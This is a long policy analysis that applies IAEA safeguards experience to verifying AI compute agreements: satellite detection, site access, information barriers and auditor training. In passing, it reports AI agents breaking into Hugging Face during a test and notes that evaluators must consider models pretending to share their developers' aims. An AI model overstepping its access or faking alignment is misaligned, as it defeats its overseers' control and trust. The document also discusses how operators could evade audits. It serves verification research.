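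A reactor is easier to find than a data centre, partly because it produces so much heat. A typical plutonium-production reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so producing 8 kg in a year requires a continuous thermal output of about 22 megawatts. That is roughly the power draw of 16,000 AI chips at 1.4 kW each. The reactor also needs shielding and equipment for handling radioactive fuel, whereas a data centre with the same heat output could pass for many kinds of lawful business.

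Nuclear activities also leave traces that a camera can't record. According to an article from Georgia Tech, outsiders have relied on satellite images, airborne radioactive particles such as xenon, and seismic data since North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009. Computation releases nothing comparable to those particles or seismic signals. Analysts looking for a hidden data centre would therefore have somewhat more heat and electricity use to look for than those seeking a centrifuge plant, but much less evidence to confirm a candidate site.

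### What the roof hides

An image cannot show whether the chips inside a building are AI chips. Heavy cooling suggests densely packed computers, but cryptocurrency mining needs a lot of cooling too. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from what the owner is thought to have bought. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips at a campus in Ulanqab, and estimates that they are Huawei's Ascend 910C.

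Satellite images can't show what a data centre's chips are computing, so they don't directly help verify the use rule, although an undeclared AI site would itself be a violation under most proposed agreements. For the location rule, an image can confirm that a declared building exists or reveal a suspicious one, but it can't show whether the declared chips are inside.

The shutdown rule looks more promising, since a hall with still fans and cold walls is probably idle. But Epoch AI has used only seven high-resolution images of Horinger since construction began in October 2023. Even daily images would be too far apart, because our site could pass the draft treaty's limit within hours of a restart. Replacing cooling equipment takes much longer, so satellites could help check whether a site that had lost it was being rebuilt.

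Auditors may also lose access to images. CGTN (2026) reports that Vantor, one of the companies whose images Epoch AI buys, restricted access to images of some parts of the Middle East during the Iran conflict. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* reports that the European Union began delaying Sentinel images of part of the Sea of Oman by a day in July 2026, at the request of the United States. A one-day delay makes little difference when construction takes 18 to 30 months, but a refusal to sell would matter a great deal, especially if the supplier's government was a party to the agreement. Auditors would therefore need contracts with companies in several countries.

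### Electricity, trade and people

A grid operator knows about a new 140-megawatt data centre long before satellite images reveal it. When xAI built its first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility published the locations and planned capacities of two substations. National statistics would be much less useful, because a 140-megawatt site uses about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.01% of China's electricity consumption. Auditors would need records for individual substations or large customers. A state hiding a data centre could falsify those records, but it would have to make them agree with the fuel burned and the power lines visible from above.

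A data centre that generates its own power can avoid the grid, but the generating equipment is itself evidence. The Federation of American Scientists reports that photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site, although the authorities had offered permits for only 15. The Federation thinks satellite images could also have shown the turbines. A 1,000-chip site, however, could run on one or two ordinary generators.

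Analysts can also use sales records to compare the chips sold with the sites they have found. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI bases its supply estimate on financial reports and analysts' estimates. By November 2026 Epoch AI believed its database of sites covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. (The 15% mentioned earlier was a share of chips.) Most of the missing 55% is presumably in lawful data centres that Epoch AI hasn't catalogued. The uncertainty is too large for this comparison to reveal our site, which would hold about 0.5% of the world's chips.

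More detailed records, such as customs data, chip makers' delivery lists and orders for large chillers or transformers, would narrow the gap because each could reveal a site's address. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers of computing power identify their customers, to learn how China uses it. Such records would also help when chips are rented, since the owner of a building may not know what its tenants are doing.

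An open-source database of the kind Krawec recommends for AI could combine these clues. For one Horinger building, Epoch AI had a local government's notice that construction was complete and an August image showing little remaining work. From these it estimated that the building would start operating in December 2026, a date neither source gave. Tags for suppliers, permits and electricity connections would make such matches easier to find, but a secret military site would produce far fewer public documents.

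People may be the best source of information about small hidden sites. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A state that chose its staff carefully, or threatened their families, could reduce both figures.

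Interviews with staff have a similar weakness, since they work only if some accomplices can't lie convincingly. National intelligence agencies can intercept communications or recruit sources without the other side's consent, but Baker and colleagues note that this approach is more adversarial and that third parties would find the results harder to verify. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept the word of the other's agencies about a site on its own territory. An international body would have to check such information against its other evidence, as the IAEA does.

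### Could the IAEA's analysts do the work?

Image analysts probably have the most transferable skills in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards. They already compare declarations with images, follow construction over time and recognise industrial equipment from above. *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2025), for example, identifies signs of activity from construction to decommissioning and rates how well three types of imagery would detect them. The Federation's guide does a simpler version of this for data centres, and its author was a trained imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch AI's database.

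An experienced analyst could therefore probably learn to measure known AI sites within a few months. Training would include cooling systems, substations in different countries and the power needs of each chip. The Fairwater mistake suggests that recognising the cooling system deserves the most practice. Analysts who maintain the Open Source Information System would need new keywords, new sources and people who understand the chip industry, but their daily tagging and checking would stay much the same.

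Public researchers already do much of the work of finding large data centres from satellite imagery and open sources. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, which shows that the work doesn't require IAEA staff. Most of those sites are in the United States, though, where companies publicise their projects and many local governments put permits online. An official body could also compare the images with confidential declarations, and could have the authority to demand an explanation of any discrepancy.

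Nobody has shown that either group can reliably find a data centre whose owner is trying to hide it. Governments could test this at modest cost by giving analysts a region, withholding all company announcements and permits, and comparing the sites the analysts find with the electricity company's list of large customers. Repeating the test for sites of 5, 20 and 50 megawatts would give negotiators the detection rates they need before deciding how small a hidden site they can commit to finding under an agreement.

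## Site access, trade secrets and security clearance

A satellite image can give auditors a reason to visit a building, but they still need permission to enter. Agreements settle in advance how much notice nuclear inspectors must give, where they may go and which individuals the state may turn away. An operator of AI chips would want the same points settled, because its most valuable property is information, which a visitor can take without removing anything physical.

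### How nuclear inspectors get in

Most inspections are routine checks of a plant's accounts and material. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice for others. Inspectors may see the accounting records but may enter only "strategic points", which the state and the IAEA have listed beforehand.

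The Agency can make some of these visits harder to predict by shortening the notice, choosing the date at random or arriving unannounced. At fuel factories it combines short notice and random dates with "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator reports the plant's activity in near real time. It can also inspect several plants at once, so that operators can't move material between them to hide a shortage from inspectors.

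A special inspection goes beyond the routine effort or the listed places. The Agency can seek one if a state's information and explanations are not enough for it to do its job, but it must consult the state first. If the matter is urgent, the Board of Governors can call on the state to act. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure, the challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notification, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024).

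States with an additional protocol also grant complementary access, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material or resolve a question about a declaration. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but only two hours, and sometimes less, for a building on a site they are already visiting. The protocol forbids the Agency to use complementary access mechanically or systematically, and such visits are fairly rare. Hiroshima for Peace lists 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant designs and 140 complementary accesses for one reporting period as pandemic restrictions eased, so complementary access made up less than 5% of the total.

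These notice periods suit material that is hard to move and leaves traces, but chips are easier to move. An operator that had lent 1,000 chips to a nearby warehouse might be able to return the 125 servers within a day. Simultaneous visits to both buildings would prevent that. Under the use rule, even two hours' notice is too long, since an operator can stop a job and delete its files in minutes. The mailbox is a better model here, and the daily hash commitments described earlier would work similarly.

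Random visit dates would help most with the location rule. Suppose an operator removes 5,000 chips for the 58 days they need to reach 10^25 FLOP, then puts them back. If auditors visit on twelve random dates a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within those 58 days is about 87%. For 10,000 chips and 29 days, the chance is 63%. If the operator knew that auditors came on the first of every month, it could barely fit the 29-day run between two visits.

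Both sides also have to agree on what the access covers. In September 2025, the day after Iran and the Agency reached a deal in Cairo, Iran's foreign minister said the deal gave inspectors no access beyond the Bushehr power plant, according to TRT Balkan's *Inspection or no inspection?* (2025). The announcement of the deal had also covered the bombed sites, but without specifics. An agreement on data centres would need to list the rooms, instruments and response times.

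### The state's right to refuse an inspector

An IAEA inspector needs a state's consent before working there. After the Board approves an inspector, the Director General sends the state the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. Under the standard agreement, the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. Under an additional protocol, it has three months, and is considered to have accepted if it doesn't reply. A state can withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

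Iran used this right in September 2023 to exclude several inspectors, including specialists in enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's head, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He condemned the decision, but the safeguards agreement permitted it. The Agency could send other inspectors, though they would know less about Iran's plants.

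A state could do similar damage to an AI auditing body by refusing very few people. Suppose ten of the body's 300 auditors can detect tampering with a network tap. A state that refused four of them would have rejected just over 1% of the staff but 40% of the people with that skill. An agreement could cap refusals within each specialism. It could also borrow a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection.

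Nuclear inspectors can't operate a plant or give orders to its staff. If they want to see a valve opened, they ask the operator to open it. The state may also send escorts, provided they don't delay the inspectors' work. If data centre auditors were also barred from operating equipment, the operator would type every command and the auditor would read the result on the operator's screen. A dishonest operator could alter what the screen shows, so auditors would need the signed readings described earlier.

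### Confidentiality rules instead of clearances

Safeguards agreements don't require inspectors to hold a security clearance from any state. Inspectors are international civil servants, and the IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Under the standard agreement, the Agency may pass on specific information about a state's safeguards only to the Board and to staff who need it for their duties. If a plant's design is particularly sensitive, the state can insist that inspectors study the documents on its premises.

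Nuclear-weapon states get similar promises. The British protocol (UK Government, 2024) restates that the Agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The Agency must also respect the security rules in force.

The United States has a stronger protection, because it decides which sites the IAEA can consider. It gives the Agency a list of eligible civilian facilities that leaves out activities of direct national security significance. The Agency selects from that list, so it can't choose a weapons laboratory that isn't on it. The US additional protocol has a similar exclusion for places and information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear sites, applies the agreements to American companies through its rules. Their section on *IAEA inspections* allows for ad hoc, routine and special inspections and complementary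 access, so a company whose plant is on the list must be ready for foreign visitors.

This exclusion does little harm to nuclear safeguards. The NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors don't need to show that no American uranium is in a bomb. A similar exclusion would do more harm to an AI agreement. If a government could exclude 5% of our example site for classified work, those 5,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. Negotiators would have to set a very low cap on excluded chips or find a way to check the classified work without seeing it.

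### Centrifuge halls and the Hexapartite project

Gas centrifuge plants are the closest nuclear precedent for protecting trade secrets. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate its isotopes, and a plant connects many centrifuges in groups called cascades. Owners had good reasons to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls, because the centrifuges' design is commercially valuable and would help another country make material for bombs.

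*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recollections from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, includes a former IAEA negotiator's account of the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Inspectors asked to enter the plant and were refused. They could have measured what went in and out from outside the halls, but he explains that they could then give no assurance that the plant wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

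According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), arguments of this kind had blocked a standard approach for over a decade. In November 1980, six countries with the technology began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom: the United States, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands. The last three ran a joint enrichment business but still found it hard to agree among themselves. Walker's archival research shows that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo without them.

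*Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that the project chose limited-frequency unannounced access after two and a half years. This approach applies to plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. Inspectors do much of their work outside the cascade halls, but they can enter the halls at short notice a limited number of times. Inside, they look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. The plant's design determines exactly what they do and how often.

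The compromise works because the owner wants to hide how each centrifuge operates, while the inspector wants to know what the whole plant is producing. Making highly enriched uranium would probably require rearranging the pipes, which an inspector can notice while walking through the plant without learning what is inside the machines. Because inspections come at short notice, the owner has little time to put the pipes back before the inspector arrives.

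To check enrichment, the project recommended a go/no-go measurement, described in *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. The instrument shows whether the gas is within the permitted range, and the inspector doesn't need the exact figure. The project's participants also wanted the same rules for every country with the technology, so that no company had to reveal more than its competitors.

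Parts of this would transfer well to data centres. Auditors checking the location rule could follow an agreed route at short notice, choose racks at random and have each selected chip sign a message. A device that showed only whether the signature was valid would be a go/no-go test. American and Chinese companies would also want equal terms. Walking the route would be much less useful for checking the use rule, because an operator can switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one without moving a cable.

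The precedent has limits even for uranium. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, consider an operator that reconfigures one eighth of a large modern plant and feeds it with uranium already enriched to 5%. The operator could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable material a month, or about one every two days. Occasional visits would be too slow to catch this, so they propose unattended instruments that would prompt a rapid follow-up. *Gas centrifuge enrichment plants inspection frequency and remote monitoring issues*, a paper from Los Alamos and the University of Glasgow, also concludes that the Agency's methods need to improve to detect undeclared production with adequate probability.

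The six countries were also on friendly terms and did not expect to fight one another. The main risks were commercial loss and the spread of the technology. They still needed more than a decade of argument and two and a half years of study to settle access, so the United States and China are unlikely to settle access to their leading AI laboratories in a few months.

### Managed access and information barriers

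Additional protocols have a more general procedure for sensitive places, called managed access. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to avoid spreading information that would help others make weapons. The arrangements must still let the Agency give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. If the state can't open a place, it should try to satisfy the inspectors by other means, perhaps at a neighbouring location.

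The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to take simple measures such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It also allows random selective access, in which inspectors choose a certain number of rooms from a larger group. Covers would work well in a data centre if the auditor only had to count racks or confirm that they were cold. Logging off the computers would defeat an audit of the use rule, because the auditor needs to check the computers themselves.

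The problem is more acute in warhead verification, because the radiation that could prove an object is a real warhead also contains clues to its design. Engineers address this with an information barrier, a closed case containing a detector and a small computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, and the case displays only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems for plutonium from weapons. The tests checked, among other things, whether plutonium was present, whether its isotopes were those of weapons-grade material, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The three parties built and demonstrated equipment but never put it into routine use.

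The host fears that the case may leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Testing the case with objects that should pass and objects that should fail helps reassure the inspector. Letting each side choose some cases at random to take apart helps reassure both, as with the network taps discussed earlier.

Physicists at Princeton have proposed a method in which the secret measurement is never recorded. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, and the parties agree that every detector should finish at about 1,000. The host secretly loads the detector with a count of 700 beforehand. A genuine warhead brings it to about 1,000, which reveals nothing, while a fake that lets 450 through brings it to 1,150. The inspector decides at random which set of loaded detectors goes with which object, so the host can't adjust a set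 to suit a fake.

Baker and colleagues want to do something similar for AI, using devices that both sides have vetted. The devices would examine models, data and code, and report only whether they meet the rule. The comparison with warheads suggests the principle could work, but the engineering is harder for AI, because a warhead detector can use a deliberately simple computer while a device that re-runs part of a training run needs AI chips. The trusted cluster of 128 chips described earlier would contain about 10^13 transistors if each chip had as many as an H100, and both governments would have to be satisfied that none of them had been arranged to falsify the results.

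### What an AI auditor might see

How much an auditor could learn depends on the rule and the instruments. The table gives a judgement of the main risks:

| Information | How an auditor might get it | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Saved states, network taps | Running the model without paying to train it |
| Code and algorithms | Reading programs, talking to engineers | Copying a better method |
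| Training data | Checking that declared data are genuine | Copying the data, or learning about the people in them |
| Chip and network layout | Walking the halls, reading the inventory | Estimating capacity and planning sabotage |
| Government workloads | Job records, traffic patterns | Learning military or intelligence priorities |

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes between weights and ideas. The weights of a leading model can represent hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, but they take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. An engineer may be able to remember an algorithm. Guards, searches and rules against personal devices can therefore stop an auditor from carrying off weights, but not from remembering an algorithm.

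Limits on outgoing data divide the two in the same way. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 × 10^12 bits. The table compares the time needed to leak it with the time for a one-page description of an algorithm, at 24,000 bits:

| Rate of leak | Full model | One-page description |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a second | 51 years | 24 seconds |
| 1 million bits a second | 18.5 days | 0.02 seconds |
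| 160 megabytes a second | 21 minutes | Almost instant |

The last rate is that of the hashes in the earlier network-tap example. If a corrupted tap sent pieces of the model instead of hashes, and nobody checked the stream, the entire model could leave the site in under an hour. The hashes should therefore stay in storage on site, where both sides can guard them, and only short summaries should leave.

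Instruments can also reveal secrets they were not meant to measure. IAPS warns of side-channel attacks, in which someone infers information such as an encryption key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. It thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. A power meter for the shutdown rule could take one reading a minute for a whole hall, which would reveal far less than millions of readings a second from a single server. Operators could reasonably insist that the meter's hardware prevent it from sampling any faster.

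Drawing partly on interviews and input from 21 security experts, IAPS finds that data centres are not on track to resist the most capable states, and that no security standard exists specifically for them. An operator therefore can't claim that auditors would breach a perfectly secure site, but weak defences also give a hostile auditor more opportunities.

### Whose clearance would count?

Government bodies that test AI models already vet their staff. In its job advertisements, the UK AI Security Institute has required a baseline check before appointment and strongly preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, with higher clearance for some posts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of a federal agency, generally reserves permanent posts for American citizens, and anyone there who handles classified information needs a clearance. American cloud companies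 also run separate data centres for classified government work, staffed by cleared US citizens.

Security clearance checks make sense when the evaluator and the developer answer to the same government, because a clearance means that a state considers a person trustworthy and loyal to it. If China sent an auditor with its highest clearance to a data centre in Texas, the clearance would do little to reassure the American operator, since it would show only that Chinese security officials trusted the auditor. The same would be true of an American clearance in China.

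The host could vet auditors itself, but this would give it a veto with no fixed deadline, and the delays would limit recruitment. A thorough vetting file also covers a person's debts, relatives and foreign contacts. Few governments would give a rival's security service such a file on one of their own specialists, because the service could use it to pressure the auditor.

The IAEA's combination of confidentiality rules and a right to refuse individual inspectors seems a better starting point. It limits what each inspector sees, in case some are disloyal. An AI body could also require American and Chinese auditors to work in pairs, with neither able to take an instrument reading alone. It could use citizens of other countries too, although the host would ask whose ally each country was. None of these measures would stop an auditor from describing an algorithm to others after returning home,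 so the agreement would need to keep auditors from seeing most algorithms.

### Does verification expose too much?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation for why arms control is so rare. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can check that its rival is doing the same, but the access it needs for this may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer restraint.

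Daley (2026) applies this to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. To check it, a monitor might want chip inventories, network traffic, utilisation and workload details. These could also reveal how fast the other country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

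Daley compares data centres with missile silos and fermenters, two examples he takes from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector must look closely to know which. A big data centre is as visible as a silo, but its workloads are as hard to distinguish as the contents of a fermenter.

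He also thinks better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI systems that help a monitor detect a violation will also help it draw other conclusions from the same data, including data it stored years ago. States will fear this and restrict what they share. The resulting uncertainty will lead critics at home to demand more access, which will revive the fear of spying.

How much uncertainty is acceptable in verification can be a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley does not describe either number as the result of a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks.

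Of the three example rules, Coe and Vaynman's argument applies mainly to the use rule, where the conflict is serious. A count of chips reveals a country's computing capacity, but outsiders can already estimate the size of large sites. A meter showing that a hall is off reveals almost nothing else.

Nuclear history also provides some evidence against the argument. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Under later treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted covered warheads. Baker concludes that secrecy concerns about AI could fall to a level that states have managed before, if engineers develop private and secure ways to inspect the chips. That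 condition would be hard to meet, given the unsolved problems described earlier.

### How far confidential devices would help

Daley's own proposal is "filterability", a requirement that the system separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He says nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which together cover much less than a whole agreement.

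Even a perfect device that displays only "yes" or "no" can leak information through its answers. Suppose that a site's largest training run is below 10^27 FLOP, and an auditor may ask whether it is above any number the auditor chooses. By choosing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the auditor can halve the range with each question and know the size of the run to within about 10^24 FLOP after ten. If the auditor could ask only whether the run was above a fixed limit, the device would reveal only which side of the limit it fell on. The agreement should therefore specify which questions auditors may ask, and how often, before anybody installs the equipment.

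False alarms are the greater difficulty. If 12 sites each run one check a day and honest work fails 1% of checks, there will be about 44 false alarms a year. After each one, the auditor will want to know what went wrong, and the operator will have to either reveal more than the device's red light or refuse and look guilty. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be fewer than one every two years. In ordinary use, confidential devices can greatly reduce the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe, but only if they are reliable enough that disputes are rare.

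An agreed procedure for failed checks would limit how much the operator has to disclose. A second, separately built device could repeat the check. If the repeat check also failed, a small mixed team could examine the disputed segment at the operator's site, under managed access, and report only its conclusion. This would still expose some information, but the operator would know in advance how much, and the auditor would have no grounds to ask for the rest of the model.

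Daley's cycle of growing demands is harder to break, because access to nuclear sites did grow over time. Baker notes that safeguards expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and that American and Soviet inspections covered intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But many states accepted the additional access after experience with a weaker system. That is a reason to start with the location rule, which needs the least sensitive information, and to test confidential devices at sites whose owners have little to hide. Daley also wants joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. His precedent is the scientific group that prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Its work took two decades, and he accepts that AI would need much shorter cycles.

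## What nuclear inspectors know and what AI auditors need to know

Nuclear inspectors and AI auditors both need to be suspicious and take careful notes, but they need very different training to carry out the procedures described so far. A nuclear inspector has to notice when someone has cut and rejoined a seal's wire. An AI auditor whose re-run doesn't match the operator's result has to judge whether the operator cheated or the chips rounded differently.

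### How the IAEA trains an inspector

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice, requires a degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. Candidates need at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field, and proof that they can write analytical reports in English. Experience inside nuclear facilities is desirable but not required. The IAEA wants its senior inspectors to have ten years in the nuclear field and extensive inspection experience.

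Recruits tend to be specialists. The World (2013) visited a course for 18 new inspectors and found that all of them had graduate degrees in nuclear engineering, chemistry or a related subject. According to a 2001 IAEA article, about 46% of all inspectors had a background in nuclear physics, nuclear engineering or related fields. Another 6% had a background in electrical or electronic engineering, so about 13 of the 213 inspectors at the time had training close to what a data centre would require. The mix may have changed since.

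Recruits under the 2025 notice had to complete a six-month training programme from March to August 2026. The 2001 article describes the core of an earlier version, a ten-week introductory course covering material accountancy, seals and cameras, and non-destructive assay (measuring nuclear material without damaging it, usually by its radiation). Recruits then practised a full inspection at a reactor, where they audited records, verified fresh and spent fuel, and documented everything as they would on a real visit. The IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) describes a similar course for 13 recruits, with written and oral tests and a final exercise at an operating nuclear power plant.

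Inspectors learn radiation measurement in a separate two-week course at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. According to Summerscales (2026), in *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*, every new inspector since 1980 has had to take it within a year of starting work. The teachers are experts on the instruments, and some of them invented the ones they teach. The trainees measure real uranium and plutonium. Gibson (2026), in *Experts training experts*, describes an exercise in which the instructor hands the class a closed container and the trainees use a detector to find out whether there is plutonium inside.

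Even then, the IAEA says, a more experienced colleague typically supervises new inspectors' first assignments, and each new inspector has a mentor for the first year.

### A day at a nuclear plant

*A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector*, by Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei, follows a team through a typical visit. Teams usually have two to ten members, depending on the plant. In the morning the inspectors load their equipment, drive to the site, sometimes for many hours, and spend about half an hour getting through security. They then meet the operator and the state's representatives, agree on the day's agenda and start reading the accountancy records.

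In the afternoon, inspectors put on protective clothing and dosimeters, which record their exposure to radiation. They work inside the plant for four to six hours, carrying up to 15 kg of equipment. They may check cameras, examine or attach seals, wipe surfaces to collect dust, or count the used fuel in a storage pond. To count the fuel, one inspector identifies each assembly through a camera while a colleague checks it against the operator's report.

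In the evening the team reviews the day's work with the plant's staff, and the coordinating inspector gives each member part of the report to write. A visit to a power plant takes four to ten hours. Verifying the full inventory of a large facility can take ten inspectors one to two weeks, or 70 to 140 person-days if they work every day. Checking the sample of 300 chips at our example site would take about seven person-days.

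Much of an inspector's work happens at a desk. Seven of the 15 duties in the 2025 vacancy notice are at headquarters or a regional office, including planning visits, reviewing surveillance and remote data, and taking part in the state evaluation groups. In 2021, around 280 inspectors spent just over 14,600 days in the field, or about 52 days each.

### Which skills depend on nuclear material

Two of an inspector's main skills would be almost useless to an AI auditor: measuring uranium and plutonium, and knowing the nuclear fuel cycle well enough to recognise when someone is misusing a plant. Inspectors spend years acquiring this knowledge, much of it before they join the IAEA.

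The rest of the job depends less on the material. Inspectors audit an operator's books and compare them with what the state has reported. They check that a building matches its design documents, collect samples, service cameras and examine seals. All of these tasks have counterparts in a data centre, with a list of chips instead of fuel assemblies.

The IAEA's training chart from 2001 suggests that the inspector skills most useful to AI auditors are largely those the agency added after 1991, when it began looking harder for undeclared activities. Of the 22 courses and other training events on the chart, nine would, by a generous reading, need only new examples to suit AI auditors: observation, communication, information security, encrypted email, software for gathering information, remote monitoring, satellite imagery, complementary access and state evaluation. All nine belong to the newer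 part of the curriculum. The older, basic courses are mostly about reactors, fuel factories and radiation.

The observation course, for example, taught inspectors to look for, recognise and remember details of structures and equipment, and to draw conclusions from anything inconsistent with the state's declaration. In a data centre, such a detail might be a fibre-optic cable that isn't on the drawings, or warm air behind a rack that the operator declared idle.

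One objection to counting observation as a general skill is that people notice what is odd only if they know what is normal. An inspector with 20 years in enrichment plants would spot a pipe in the wrong place, but might walk past an undeclared network switch because every cabinet in the hall looks equally strange. The objection is strong for the use rule, where the signs of a violation are mostly in software. It is weaker for the location and shutdown rules, since an empty slot or a broken seal looks much the same in any industry.

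Experience with uncooperative states may be the hardest skill to find elsewhere. Inspectors work under escort, and the government they report on may dispute anything they write. The vacancy notice lists the ability to "observe and report concisely and accurately", and senior inspectors coordinate the follow-up of anomalies and take part in negotiations with national authorities. Iran disputed the origin of the uranium particles found in swipes from the workshop in Tehran, but the control swipes, sealed bags and duplicate analyses left it little room to deny that the particles were there. An AI auditor who accuses a state of faking a training run will need equally good records of who handled each device and when.

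### Who audits AI now

People who audit AI today mostly test models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that evaluators typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Another kind of evaluation examines the company's safety procedures.

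Government institutes do part of this work. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members of an international network of these institutes. Small private organisations do much of the rest. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names Apollo Research, Transluce and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), and says that most evaluators are nonprofits.

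METR also investigates incidents, which is the closest any of these groups comes to a nuclear inspector's work. With Redwood Research, another nonprofit, it documented how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR proposes investigating such cases by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. IAEA inspectors also follow up anomalies by comparing records with explanations, though they can rarely question a company's staff so freely.

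AI evaluators are modest about what their tests prove. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who face deception by operators but not by the material itself, evaluators must also consider whether a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims while they test it.

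These skills would help with part of the use rule, particularly if an agreement limits what models can do. But testing a model doesn't show how many chips trained it, where they were or what the rest of the site was doing. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. He also finds that policy researchers write about hardware checks without engaging much with the engineering, while hardware engineers seldom consider governance. Few people have had a reason to learn both fields.

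### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI quickly said it would do the same. Later that month both signed a voluntary accord at the White House, along with Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI. The accord includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

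Anthropic moved first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to the redactions without revealing what they cover.

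METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

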